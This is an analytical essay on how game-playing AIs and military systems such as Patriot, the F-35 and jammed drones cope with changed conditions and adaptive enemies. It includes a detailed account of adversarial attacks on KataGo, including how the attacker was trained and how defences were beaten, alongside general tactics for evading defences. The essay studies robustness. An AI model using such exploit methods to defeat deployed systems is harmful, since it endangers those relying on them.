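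Eight days before OpenAI Five's match against OG, its engineers moved it to version 7.21d of Dota 2, and it still won. They could do this because Valve, the game's developer, had released the new version openly, so they didn't have to infer from a string of defeats that the rules had changed. They could also run thousands of copies of the real game at once and, at the project's peak, used 1,536 GPUs solely to adjust the network.

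The second agent, which was trained from scratch rather than repeatedly patched, used about a fifth of the computing power and beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. It also benefited from everything the engineers had learned the first time, so the comparison overstates the advantage of starting fresh. Even so, Berner and colleagues found that the patched program had levelled off below the skill a fresh one could reach.

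### Chess variants and altered Atari games

Retraining AlphaZero was practical enough for DeepMind to start again when it changed the rules of chess. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) tried nine rule changes, including abolishing castling, letting pawns move sideways and letting players capture their own pieces. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, helped judge which variants made for interesting play.

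AlphaZero played all the chess variants very well, but the researchers trained a separate network from scratch for each one, so only the learning method had to carry over. The study was about the design of chess, so it did not test how a network trained on ordinary chess would play if the rules changed mid-game. It is good evidence that one method can master many sets of rules when people first write each set into a simulator.

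Experiments with Atari games come closer to testing how a program handles surprise, because the researchers changed the game without retraining the program. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained a standard learning program on the normal game, then moved the paddle slightly higher or put an unbreakable wall in front of the bricks. The program's scores fell sharply, though a person would hardly need to adjust. The researchers' own system, which learned cause-and-effect rules about objects, did far better, but they had given it the objects instead of making it find them in the image.

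Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) tested game-playing programs on the alternative modes that Atari's designers had built into their games. Programs trained on the default mode generally did badly on the others. Standard techniques that limit how closely a network fits its training made what it learned more reusable, so it needed less new practice after a change. These networks were small by today's standards, and their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The results do distinguish how well a system plays when the change arrives from how quickly it recovers with more training, which reports of "adaptation" often conflate.

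### An opponent that training never produced

In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, without changing the rules of Go. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could use KataGo's network to predict the replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first attack exploited the way Go games end, which is when both players pass. The attacker found positions in which KataGo passed too early and lost under the strict scoring rules that computers use. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

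The researchers repeated the training against this patched version of KataGo and found a much more serious weakness. The new attacker drew KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it, which decided the game. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, already far above human strength, the attack won 97% of games. At ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of a smaller set of 50 games.

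In these defeats, KataGo usually estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered the estimate only one move before it lost the ring. The attacker was so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games, then used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time. The researcher won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs the same way.

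Every move in these games was legal, but an assumption about the opponent failed. KataGo had trained almost entirely against itself, and a copy of KataGo was unlikely to spend a game building an odd ring-shaped trap. Volley fire similarly violated an assumption built into the Q-53 radar, but volleys were already a known tactic, whereas KataGo's users had studied its games for years without finding the ring attack.

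### Two years of repairs

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the practice games from ring positions. The original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the one Wu had adopted. In the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a transformer, the type of network used in language models, in case the weakness came from KataGo's older design. Each defended program then faced newly trained attackers:

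| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no training on rings | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further positions added | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 42% |
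| Transformer program | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' own summary, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. One new attack on the version that had gone through nine rounds won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. The "gift" attack, which had the highest win rate against a repaired KataGo (91% at 512 positions), also became much weaker when KataGo searched more. But KataGo outplays people with well under 512 positions per move, so the 91% is still a real failure.

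The gift attack also shows that a program can play badly under a rule that is written into it. Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo trained under this rule from the start, and one of its inputs marks the forbidden moves. Yet in the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit, and the rule then blocks the recapture it needs.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing. Over their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. But each defence covered little beyond the attacks that had prompted it. KataGo learned to handle one kind of ring of stones and then lost to a bigger one. A person sees the different rings as the same trick and can explain to a novice how to avoid it.

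Self-play is the suspected cause, since the weakness also appears in the transformer program and in Go programs by other developers. A program that plays only against itself may learn a way of judging whether a group is safe that works in nearly all of those games. Training against varied opponents might fix this, as might letting the program keep learning while an attacker probes it, but neither idea has yet had a comparable test in Go.

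The newest published attack tests appear to date from 2024. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems*, from December 2025, still cites the attacks as a known weakness of KataGo. KataGo has since gained its own transformer network. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that the network misreads fewer complicated fights. That is an improvement in normal play, and the 2024 transformer program also lost to the ring attack, so it is still unclear whether the new network can resist a determined attacker.

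### A human win in 2026

In July 2026 the world's top Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo two games to one. He had a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points at the start, and did not use a ring attack. In an interview about the match in Lantz's *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse says that another program, FineArt, wins roughly 90% of casual games against professionals who have the same handicap.

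The other conditions also favoured Shin. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that Shin had five hours per game plus 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. According to Morse, the organisers had turned down a setting that makes KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap. They plan to make the program stronger for a match next year.

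Shin lost the first game after KataGo played an odd opening move. Shin took the move as a sign that the program was trying to exploit a human opponent, played too cautiously, and then attacked too hard to make up for it. In the second game Shin chose a famously long and complicated corner sequence, having memorised the correct replies by studying KataGo's analysis. The sequence filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to recover the 18 points. KataGo has no information about who its opponent is or what that person has memorised. Shin won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

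In the match, Shin used knowledge of how the machine works to choose a kind of game in which its advantage counted for less. The result does not show that people have caught up with Go programs on equal terms. Lohn (2020), in *What Chess Can Teach Us About the Future of AI and War*, predicted that a side with worse computers may use a related tactic in war, steering the fighting towards situations for which there is little data. Shin, also the weaker side, did nearly the reverse by choosing a sequence that was among the most heavily studied in Go.

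### From a simulated dogfight to a real aircraft

This research moved from games to military hardware with air combat. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, AI programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. The winner, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced human pilot in every round. Much of its advantage came from precise shots taken while the two aircraft approached head-on. Scharre notes that air forces ban this shot in training because the aircraft may collide. The software learned the tactic during its own training, without Heron's engineers programming it.

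The simulation made the task easier in several ways. It involved only two aircraft, armed only with guns. The program received its opponent's exact position and movement from the simulator, whereas a pilot has to search the sky and a real aircraft depends on imperfect sensors. The program could also make head-on passes freely, because a simulated collision kills nobody. It did not have to find an enemy or decide whether an unknown aircraft was one.

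DARPA then moved the work to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it. AI agents first flew it in December 2022, with safety pilots on board, and the team found that the aircraft behaved differently from the simulation in some ways. In September 2023 an agent flew the X-62A in close-range mock combat against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not announce who won.

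When DARPA made the dogfights public in April 2024, it said that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The agents also had to follow the safety rules that human pilots follow in practice combat, which the 2020 simulation had not enforced. This made the real task different from the one Heron's program had won, because the rules were meant to prevent head-on gun attacks. Engineers could still adjust the software between flights and fly it again soon afterwards, because they controlled the aircraft, the airspace and the opponent.

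Other projects have since taken AI pilots beyond close-range dogfights. In May and June 2025 Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, and the German company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter controlled by Helsing's AI agent. The agent manoeuvred for long-range missile combat and told the pilot when to fire, and on one flight the opponent was another real Gripen. Later that year the US Air Force began flying prototypes of two uncrewed fighters, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. These flights show that software can handle a combat aircraft in planned tests, but opponents in such tests do not get months to study the software and look for a weakness like the one KataGo has with ring-shaped groups of stones.

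### How far the lessons carry over to weapons

Berner and colleagues suggested that their methods could solve any two-sided contest of a certain kind, provided that it can be "simulated in parallel across hundreds of thousands of instances". Engineers can meet that condition for the flight of an aircraft or a missile, which they understand well enough to simulate closely. A program can therefore learn superhuman control in simulation and correct the remaining errors in flight tests. Engineers have no comparable simulator for what an enemy will think of next. The advantages that Scharre expects from military AI, such as speed, precision and coordination, are therefore most credible for the parts of combat that depend on physics.

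Defending a military AI system may be even harder than defending a Go program. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because a program should be easy to defend there. An attacker can only place stones or pass, both sides see the whole board, and the program already plays far better than any person. An enemy in war has many more options, including hiding, jamming a sensor or attacking a different target.

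In one important respect, though, a Go program is easier to attack than a weapon, because the researchers could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of KataGo. Training the first ring attack used about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. An enemy rarely has a working copy of a weapon's software to practise on, unless it captures the weapon or steals the code. Secrecy therefore gives some protection. When Wang and colleagues tested their attacker on two Go programs it had never trained against, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games.

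Keeping a model secret gives less protection against a person who understands its weakness. Human players who had learned the ring attack beat programs whose networks they could not inspect, including the closed-source FineArt. Copies of a frozen model are identical, so a trick that works against one vehicle will probably work against the whole fleet until somebody updates the model.

The quickest repair in these games was in poker. During a long match against Libratus, a superhuman poker program, professionals occasionally found situations that it handled badly. Scharre describes how its developers had it work through those situations overnight. The developers knew the rules, had a record of the play and could tell which hands had gone wrong. By contrast, when a weapon misses, its users may not even know that there was a target.

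## How enemies change the conditions and how weapons are updated

Unlike Valve, which announces its changes to Dota 2, an enemy gives no notice when it changes its methods. It gains most while the other side still trusts equipment that no longer works, so it has good reason to hide the change and save it for an important attack.

An enemy can fly a missile along a different path, move a radio link to another frequency or attack from a direction the radar does not face. Invalidating the assumptions that the other side's equipment relies on is one of the main ways to win, and it works until somebody corrects the equipment. The time needed to correct a weapon is therefore part of its performance, just as its range is.

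### Why automation needs a stable problem

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, by the international security scholar Jon Lindsay, explains why automation that works well in business often disappoints in war. Drawing on economics, Lindsay argues that current AI automates prediction, which here means using available information to fill in missing information, such as the fastest route or the contents of an image. Prediction is only useful alongside good data and judgement, the economists' term for deciding which outcomes are worth having. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

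Institutions supply the data and the agreement on goals that automation depends on. A ride-hailing company can automate route-finding and billing because standardised maps exist, the company has records of many earlier trips, and everyone involved broadly agrees on what a good trip is. It still leaves the driver to handle crowded streets. Technical standards, contracts and courts keep the company's problems much the same from month to month.

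War weakens all of these supports. The enemy hides or falsifies data, and people on the same side disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Lindsay therefore expects automation to work best in the military work that most resembles peacetime work, such as logistics, personnel and medicine. Some combat tasks also suit automation, because an army is an institution whose drills and procedures make part of the work regular.

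If a force depends on data and judgement, a sensible enemy will attack both. It can feed the system false data, or move the fighting to places and kinds of target the system was not trained for. The second tactic also creates a problem that engineers cannot solve, because if the enemy starts operating among civilians in a new way, commanders have to decide again what they want the machine to do. Lindsay concludes that armies relying more on AI will need more people to run and repair it.

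Parts of the article are dated, including its remark that general AI is still science fiction, but its point about incentives still holds because it doesn't depend on how capable the software is. Institutions can keep a task stable, but so can physics, as it does for a counterbattery radar. A Patriot air-defence battery works in the middle of combat, against an enemy with whom it shares no standards or courts. It intercepts ballistic missiles automatically, as Yurii Ihnat of Ukraine's air force explains in Euromaidan Press' *Russian multi-direction attacks and mixed tactics push Patriots to their operational limits*. Its task stays stable only as long as enemy missiles fall without manoeuvring.

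### From noticing a failure to installing a repair

Armies have always patched their software in the field. Parnas, the critic of Reagan's missile shield, recalled programmers flying out to navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. Only such repairs, Parnas argued, make military software reliable, and a nuclear missile attack lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for them. Most wars do leave time. The work that has to fit into it, the update cycle, has seven steps:

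1. **Notice.** Somebody realises that performance has dropped and that the cause is not bad luck, a tired crew or a shortage of ammunition.
2. **Collect data.** Units record what the sensors saw and what the system did in response.
3. **Diagnose.** Engineers work out which assumption has failed.
4. **Change.** They rewrite the code, or gather new examples and retrain the model.
5. **Test.** They try the new version against the enemy's new method and also against the old ones, because a correction can break something that used to work.
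6. **Distribute.** The new version travels to every unit that needs it.
7. **Install.** Crews take the equipment out of action, load the software and learn what is different.

A simple measure shows how much the total matters. Suppose that the enemy changes its method at regular intervals and that each update fully restores performance:

share of time out of date = length of update cycle ÷ time between enemy changes

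If the enemy changes its method every 42 days and an update takes 14, the system is out of date for the first 14 days of each period, or a third of the time, and works properly for the other 28. If an update takes 42 days or more, the enemy has changed its method again by the time each update arrives, so the system is always out of date.

| Length of update cycle | Out of date if the enemy changes every 42 days | Out of date if the enemy changes every 14 days |
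|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 17% | 50% |
| 14 days | 33% | 100% |
| 28 days | 67% | 100% |
| 42 days | 100% | 100% |

The update cycle starts on the day the enemy changes the conditions, which may be long before anyone notices. A team that can write a patch in two days may still have a two-month cycle if crews spent most of that time blaming the weapon's failures on the weather.

A weapon with outdated software can still be useful. Suppose a weapon succeeds 80% of the time when its software is current and 20% when it is not. If the enemy changes the conditions every 42 days and each update takes 14 days, the software is out of date a third of the time, and the weapon's average success rate is ⅔ × 80 + ⅓ × 20 = 60%. Cutting the update time to seven days raises the average to 70%, even though the weapon performs no better when its software is current.

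The measure leaves out the enemy's choice of timing. A system that is current 95% of the time may still fail on the first night of an offensive if the enemy has saved a new method for it. But changing methods takes money and effort and sometimes reduces performance, and an enemy that runs out of new ideas may return to an old method that the software can already handle.

### Dhahran, February 1991

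The Patriot failure at Dhahran is one of the few cases in which most of these steps have publicly known dates. Congressional auditors reconstructed the failure in GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) after interviewing the army's software maintainers and checking the key calculations themselves.

Iraq's Scud missiles flew at about five times the speed of sound, more than twice as fast as the aircraft that engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot down. When the Patriot's radar picked up a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and examined only that patch of sky, called the "range gate". The system treated an object inside the gate as a Scud, and the battery could fire. If the gate was in the wrong place, the system lost the missile.

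The prediction depended on the time, which an internal clock counted in tenths of a second. The computer had to convert this count into seconds, and one tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The machine kept only 24 binary digits, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tick. Alpha Battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours:

- ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
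- clock error: 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO puts the error at 0.3433 seconds and the resulting shift of the range gate at 687 metres, which corresponds to a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere, GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the shift closer to 575 metres. Both distances are far greater than the 137 metres at which, according to GAO, the system would lose its target.

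An earlier software update was partly responsible for the fault at Dhahran. Robert Skeel, a computer scientist, explained in the newsletter SIAM News in 1992 that programmers had recently added a more accurate time conversion but had not inserted it everywhere it was needed, so the computer was subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one. If every calculation had used the same slow clock, the errors would have cancelled in the subtraction and done no harm.

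The army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February 1991, its Patriot project office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running. The data came from Israel because American commanders had chosen not to use their portable recorders, fearing that these might shut the system down. Project officials assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for so long, but they corrected the timing anyway and released the new software on 16 February.

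They did not use the Israeli data to work out when a battery would fail, although the calculation is simple. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. A shift of 20% in eight hours is 2.5 percentage points an hour, so it would reach 50% after 20 hours. A message of 21 February warned crews about "very long run times" but gave no number of hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud hit the barracks.

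The update cycle took 15 days from the arrival of the Israeli data. Engineers took five days to diagnose the fault and change the code, and arranging flights and trucks in wartime took the other ten. Installation would have taken another hour or two, during which the battery would have been switched off. Crews had to accept this gap in their defences for each of the six software changes the army made during the war.

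Restarting the system was another remedy. It took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. If the message of 21 February had included an instruction to restart every few hours, Alpha Battery could have kept its range gate in place with the old software. People who depend on distant engineers sometimes need only a single number from them, such as how often to restart.

Iraq did not cause the clock error and presumably did not know about it. Designers have to correct this kind of error, but the correction lasts. The army later ran an endurance test to look for other faults that appear after long running times, and no enemy could affect the result. The same designers have to respond when an enemy adapts, but their success gives the enemy a reason to change again. The calculation with 42 and 14 days applies only to enemy adaptation.

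An enemy can deliberately cause a failure that first appeared in testing. Once testers had published the Q-53 radar's trouble with mortar volleys, any enemy with three mortars could exploit it.

### Patriot in Ukraine, 2025

More than thirty years later, a much improved Patriot faced an enemy that was deliberately adapting to it. Russia's main ballistic missile, the ground-launched Iskander-M, has a range of up to 500 kilometres, and Patriot is the only system in Ukraine that can shoot it down. The most capable version of Patriot fires the PAC-3 interceptor, which has to collide with the incoming warhead, so a small error in predicting the warhead's path can cause a miss.

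In spring 2025 that path became harder to predict. The War Zone's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* cites a report by US inspectors general, based on Defense Intelligence Agency information, which said Ukraine had "struggled to consistently use" Patriot against missiles that could now change trajectory and manoeuvre. According to *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (Balachuk, 2025), a summary of Financial Times reporting, the missiles follow a normal path at first, then dive steeply or swerve near the target.

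The most widely repeated figures, from the same Financial Times report, are that Ukraine intercepted 37% of ballistic missiles in August 2025 and 6% in September. The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine’s Patriot Defenses* (2025) traces them to Ukrainian air force data compiled by the Centre for Information Resilience, a research group. Other counts make it hard to treat the two figures as a before-and-after measurement of Russia's change.

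*Iskander*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, gives an interception rate of 37% for June to September. An air war monitor published by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation and Kyiv Dialogue gives 44% for August alone. September's 6% is also based on few missiles. Kyiv Dialogue counted 108 ballistic missiles in October, 240% more than in September, which implies about 32 that month. Six per cent of 32 is about two interceptions, and three more would have raised the rate to about 16%.

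RUSI used a longer series of data on the Iskander-M and the similar North Korean KN-23:

| Period in 2025 | Missiles fired | Intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January until summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1–24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% |

On these figures, the summer was unusually good, and in autumn the rate fell back to roughly its spring level. Between June and September, Ukraine intercepted nothing in 36 of the 50 attacks, and six engagements accounted for 52 of the 67 interceptions. A monthly percentage may therefore depend mainly on whether one or two well-defended cities were attacked that month. Ukraine had about six Patriot batteries, so many missiles landed in places that no Patriot was defending, and these were not Patriot failures.

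RUSI still sees a downward trend since 2024 where Patriot was known to be present, and American intelligence and Ukrainian officials agree that Russia changed its missiles. There is good evidence for the change, but a fall from 37% to 6% is a poor estimate of its effect.

Diagnosis has been no easier, at least in public. RUSI weighs three explanations. Russia may be firing the Iskander on a higher and steeper path, so that it arrives faster. The force a missile can use to turn depends on air pressure against its surfaces, which rises with the square of its speed:

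pressure = ½ × air density × speed²

A missile that arrives twice as fast can turn with four times the force. The tradeoff is a shorter range, which would fit Russia's recent choice of nearer targets. But the PAC-3 has hit test targets that were much faster than an Iskander, which suggests it ought to cope with the manoeuvres. Patriot's older PAC-2 interceptors, which Ukraine also uses, may cope less well.

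The second possibility is that Russia improved the missile's decoys. The Iskander can carry six in its base, and Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia modernizes Iskander-M missiles making them harder to shoot down* quotes Ihnat saying the missiles release radar decoys as they near the target. If Russia's change was mainly in software, as several reports suggest, decoys fit better than a steeper path, because a steeper path would need little new code. There is no direct evidence for this. The third explanation, that Russia fires more missiles at once, is the weakest, because Ukraine seems to do better against large salvos than small ones.

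These explanations require different corrections. Software written to handle a late turn does not help distinguish a warhead from a decoy. Ihnat also says that a Patriot battery faces one way during an attack and that Russia has begun to fire from several directions, a problem that has little to do with the missile's design. Moving a battery or adding another may address this better than any software patch.

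A Western official told the Financial Times that the first sign of the change was a noticeable drop in interceptions. Ukraine passed its engagement data to the Pentagon and the manufacturers, who used them to prepare updates, but officials said that the updates often lagged behind Russia's improvements. On 7 November 2025, Major General Borys Kremenetskyi, Ukraine's defence attaché in Washington, said that Raytheon and Lockheed Martin were still working on the problem (Roaten, *Ukraine works with RTX, Lockheed to update Patriot air defences*).

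The intelligence assessment covered the months up to 30 June, so at least 130 days had passed since the missiles changed. If no partial fix arrived in that time, an enemy able to find a new method every four months could have kept ahead of Patriot indefinitely. Neither company appears to have announced a fix, though both would have good reason to keep one secret.

Results from 2026 can't show whether a fix worked, because Ukraine has been running out of interceptors, and even perfect software would make little difference to a battery without them. Michigan Public's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026) reports an attack in which Ukraine stopped one of 27 ballistic missiles, and President Zelenskyy blamed the shortage. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports 26 interceptions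 from September to November, against an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, and its sources also describe empty launchers.

The shortage has pushed Ukraine towards targeting launchers, which avoids the update cycle because a launcher on the ground is vulnerable however well its missile can turn. *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (Associated Press, 2026) describes attempts to destroy Russian launchers before they fire.

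Some changes also need new hardware. In October 2026 Lockheed Martin presented the PAC-3 Edge, an interceptor for fast, manoeuvring threats. Reuters' *Lockheed Martin unveils PAC-3 Edge interceptor designed to counter hypersonic threats* (2026) lists a new seeker, improved flight controls and a new rocket motor. Lockheed did not present it as a reply to the altered Iskander. Still, if an enemy missile can out-turn an interceptor, a software update cannot fix the problem, and new hardware takes far longer to produce than new software.

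### Threat libraries and the F-35

Air forces have long expected enemies to change their radar signals, and they employ permanent staff to keep up with the changes. A military aircraft carries a receiver that detects radar signals and compares each one with a threat library, a stored list of known radars and characteristics such as their frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses. When a signal matches an entry, the aircraft can warn the pilot and select a way to jam the radar.

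Suppose the library lists a missile radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second. If the enemy reprogrammes it to send 1,300, the receiver may report an unknown signal or match it to something harmless. Programmers can widen the permitted range to cover 1,300, but a wider range also covers more harmless radars, such as those on fishing boats. The Q-53's designers faced the same choice between missing shells and reporting aircraft.

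Armed forces exploit this dependence by reserving some radar settings, known as war reserve modes, for wartime. Opponents cannot record the resulting signals in peacetime, so a library that was complete and correct before a war may be wrong as soon as it begins.

The F-35 fighter's mission data files specify what its sensors search for and help its software identify what they find. Specialists at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida build and test American files for particular regions of the world. The files are separate from the aircraft's main software, so the specialists can add data on another radar without rewriting the program that flies the jet. Storing the facts an enemy is likely to change separately from the rest of the code is one of the few ways to design a weapon for faster updates.

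The files still have to be tested. In the late 2010s DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, repeatedly warned that the laboratory did not have enough equipment to imitate the dense air defences of a major power. Without that equipment, specialists could load a new file quickly but could not be sure how it would perform against those defences.

F-35s probably encountered this problem in early 2022, while patrolling NATO's eastern border around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded their wing, later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an aircraft had failed to identify a Russian-made SA-20 air-defence system, and he thought the system might have been using a war reserve mode. The pilots could tell that the library was wrong only because intelligence reports showed that the SA-20 was there. The F-35's library depended on specialists to add the missing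 entry, though engineers are also working on jammers that devise their own response to an unfamiliar signal.

### Drones and jamming

The same contest moves much faster with small drones over Ukraine. A pilot steers the drone by radio and watches video from its camera, so both signals have to get through. The enemy sets up a jammer on the drone's frequency, and the drone unit changes frequency. The enemy then builds a jammer that covers a wider band, and the drone's makers fit a radio that hops between channels. Many of these changes need only a new setting or a cheap part, and Ukrainian units often have workshops close behind the front where technicians make the changes.

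From 2024 both armies also began to fly drones that do not use radio. The pilot sends commands and receives video through a thin fibre-optic cable that trails behind the drone. Jamming has no effect on the cable, and no software update to a jammer can change that, so defenders hung nets over roads and tried to shoot the drones down. An army that measured its progress only by how fast it updated its jammers would have missed this change.

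Reliable figures for the length of these cycles are scarce because neither army publishes its failures. One of the clearest examples is Excalibur, an American shell guided by satellite signals. In March 2024 Dan Patt, a defence technology specialist at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a congressional hearing that Excalibur had hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, the rate was 6%. Patt said a new weapon works at its best for only about two weeks.

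These figures come from testimony and may reflect particular units or stretches of the front, but they suggest that an enemy change every 42 days is a realistic assumption for weapons that depend on radio signals. At that pace, a manufacturer on another continent that takes three months to field a correction would always be at least one change behind.

Patriot's engineers have to test updates far more thoroughly than a drone workshop does, so they should not be expected to work as fast. If a technician's new radio setting fails, the unit loses a cheap drone and tries again in the afternoon. A bad Patriot update could leave a city undefended or make the system fire at friendly aircraft, as Patriot batteries did in 2003. Hurried updates are most dangerous for some of the weapons that most need to be updated quickly.

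## Whether a system can tell that its assumptions no longer hold

So far, people have had to notice that a weapon is failing before repairs could begin, as they did with Patriot in Ukraine and with the F-35's threat library. A weapon that could detect such failures itself could stop and alert its operators, so commanders could leave it unsupervised for longer. Software can already detect some kinds of change. It is least reliable against an enemy who has studied how it works, and even a good detector may stop the weapon far more often than necessary.

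### Confidence and familiarity

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The inputs may look different, as when a camera system trained on summer images is used in snow. Or they may look the same while the right answer changes, as when an enemy starts moving troops in buses that used to carry only civilians. Software could in principle detect the snow from the images alone, but not the change in who is riding the buses.

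A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about nine in ten of the labels it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Engineers measure calibration on test data, and the result may not hold for other data. Out-of-distribution detection is the separate task of judging whether an input resembles the training data at all. A model can reasonably have low confidence about something familiar, such as a tank half hidden by a wall, and it can have very high confidence about something that was never in its training data.

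Engineers often use low confidence as a warning sign anyway, because the network produces the number at no extra cost:

1. The network gives a raw score to each label it has learned.
2. A formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides by the total.
3. The software treats the largest share as its confidence.
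4. If the confidence is below a threshold, the software withholds the label and refers the image to a person. Engineers choose the threshold on familiar images, for instance so that 95% of them pass.

Suppose an image of a missile launcher scores 4 for "launcher", 1.5 for "lorry" and 1 for "tractor":

e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹·⁵ + e¹) = 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 4.5 + 2.7) ≈ 88%

Now suppose an image of a fairground ride scores 0, −2.5 and −3. All three scores are four points lower, because the ride matches none of the labels well:

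e⁰ ÷ (e⁰ + e⁻²·⁵ + e⁻³) = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.08 + 0.05) ≈ 88%

Softmax keeps only the differences between the scores, so the ride gets the same confidence as the launcher, and a threshold of 80% accepts both. Some detectors use the raw scores instead, or compare an image's internal features with those of the training images. These methods help, but an unfamiliar object can still happen to score highly. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey from 2019, explains that rejecting uncertain inputs is not enough because "unknowns need not appear to be uncertain to a learning system".

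### The Air Force's targeting test

In late 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, the program had performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Its testers then gave it data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own confidence was 90%.

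The 90% was therefore the program's estimate of its own accuracy. Simpson gave neither a measured accuracy for the original conditions nor the number of images. If every label came with a confidence of about 90%, a threshold of 80% would have accepted all of them, and three in four would have been wrong. The case illustrates misplaced confidence well, but because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, it cannot show how much a new viewpoint alone reduces accuracy.

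Simpson blamed the training data. Better data are hard to get because engineers can't photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle, as they can pedestrians. Researchers increasingly supplement the data with artificial images, which are based on assumptions about how the real missile looks.

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Missy Cummings (2021) calls this kind of failure brittleness, which occurs when an algorithm "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". When snow covers part of a lane marking, for instance, a driver can infer where the line runs, but a vision system may lose it. Engineers usually respond by collecting more examples, but Cummings doubts that they can ever collect enough, because every new sensor or condition requires more. This definition covers how well a system performs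 but not whether it can detect its own failures. A brittle system that reliably reported its failures would be far safer than one that kept reporting 90% confidence as it failed.

More recent military writing suggests that vision systems still have this weakness. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) warns that a target recogniser may excel in clear weather but fail in fog or against camouflage, and that developers struggle to predict which conditions will make it fail. It recommends much wider testing before anyone fields such a system, perhaps thousands of simulated sorties, and monitoring afterwards. The paper argues for a way to assess readiness and does not provide new measurements of how often current vision models fail.

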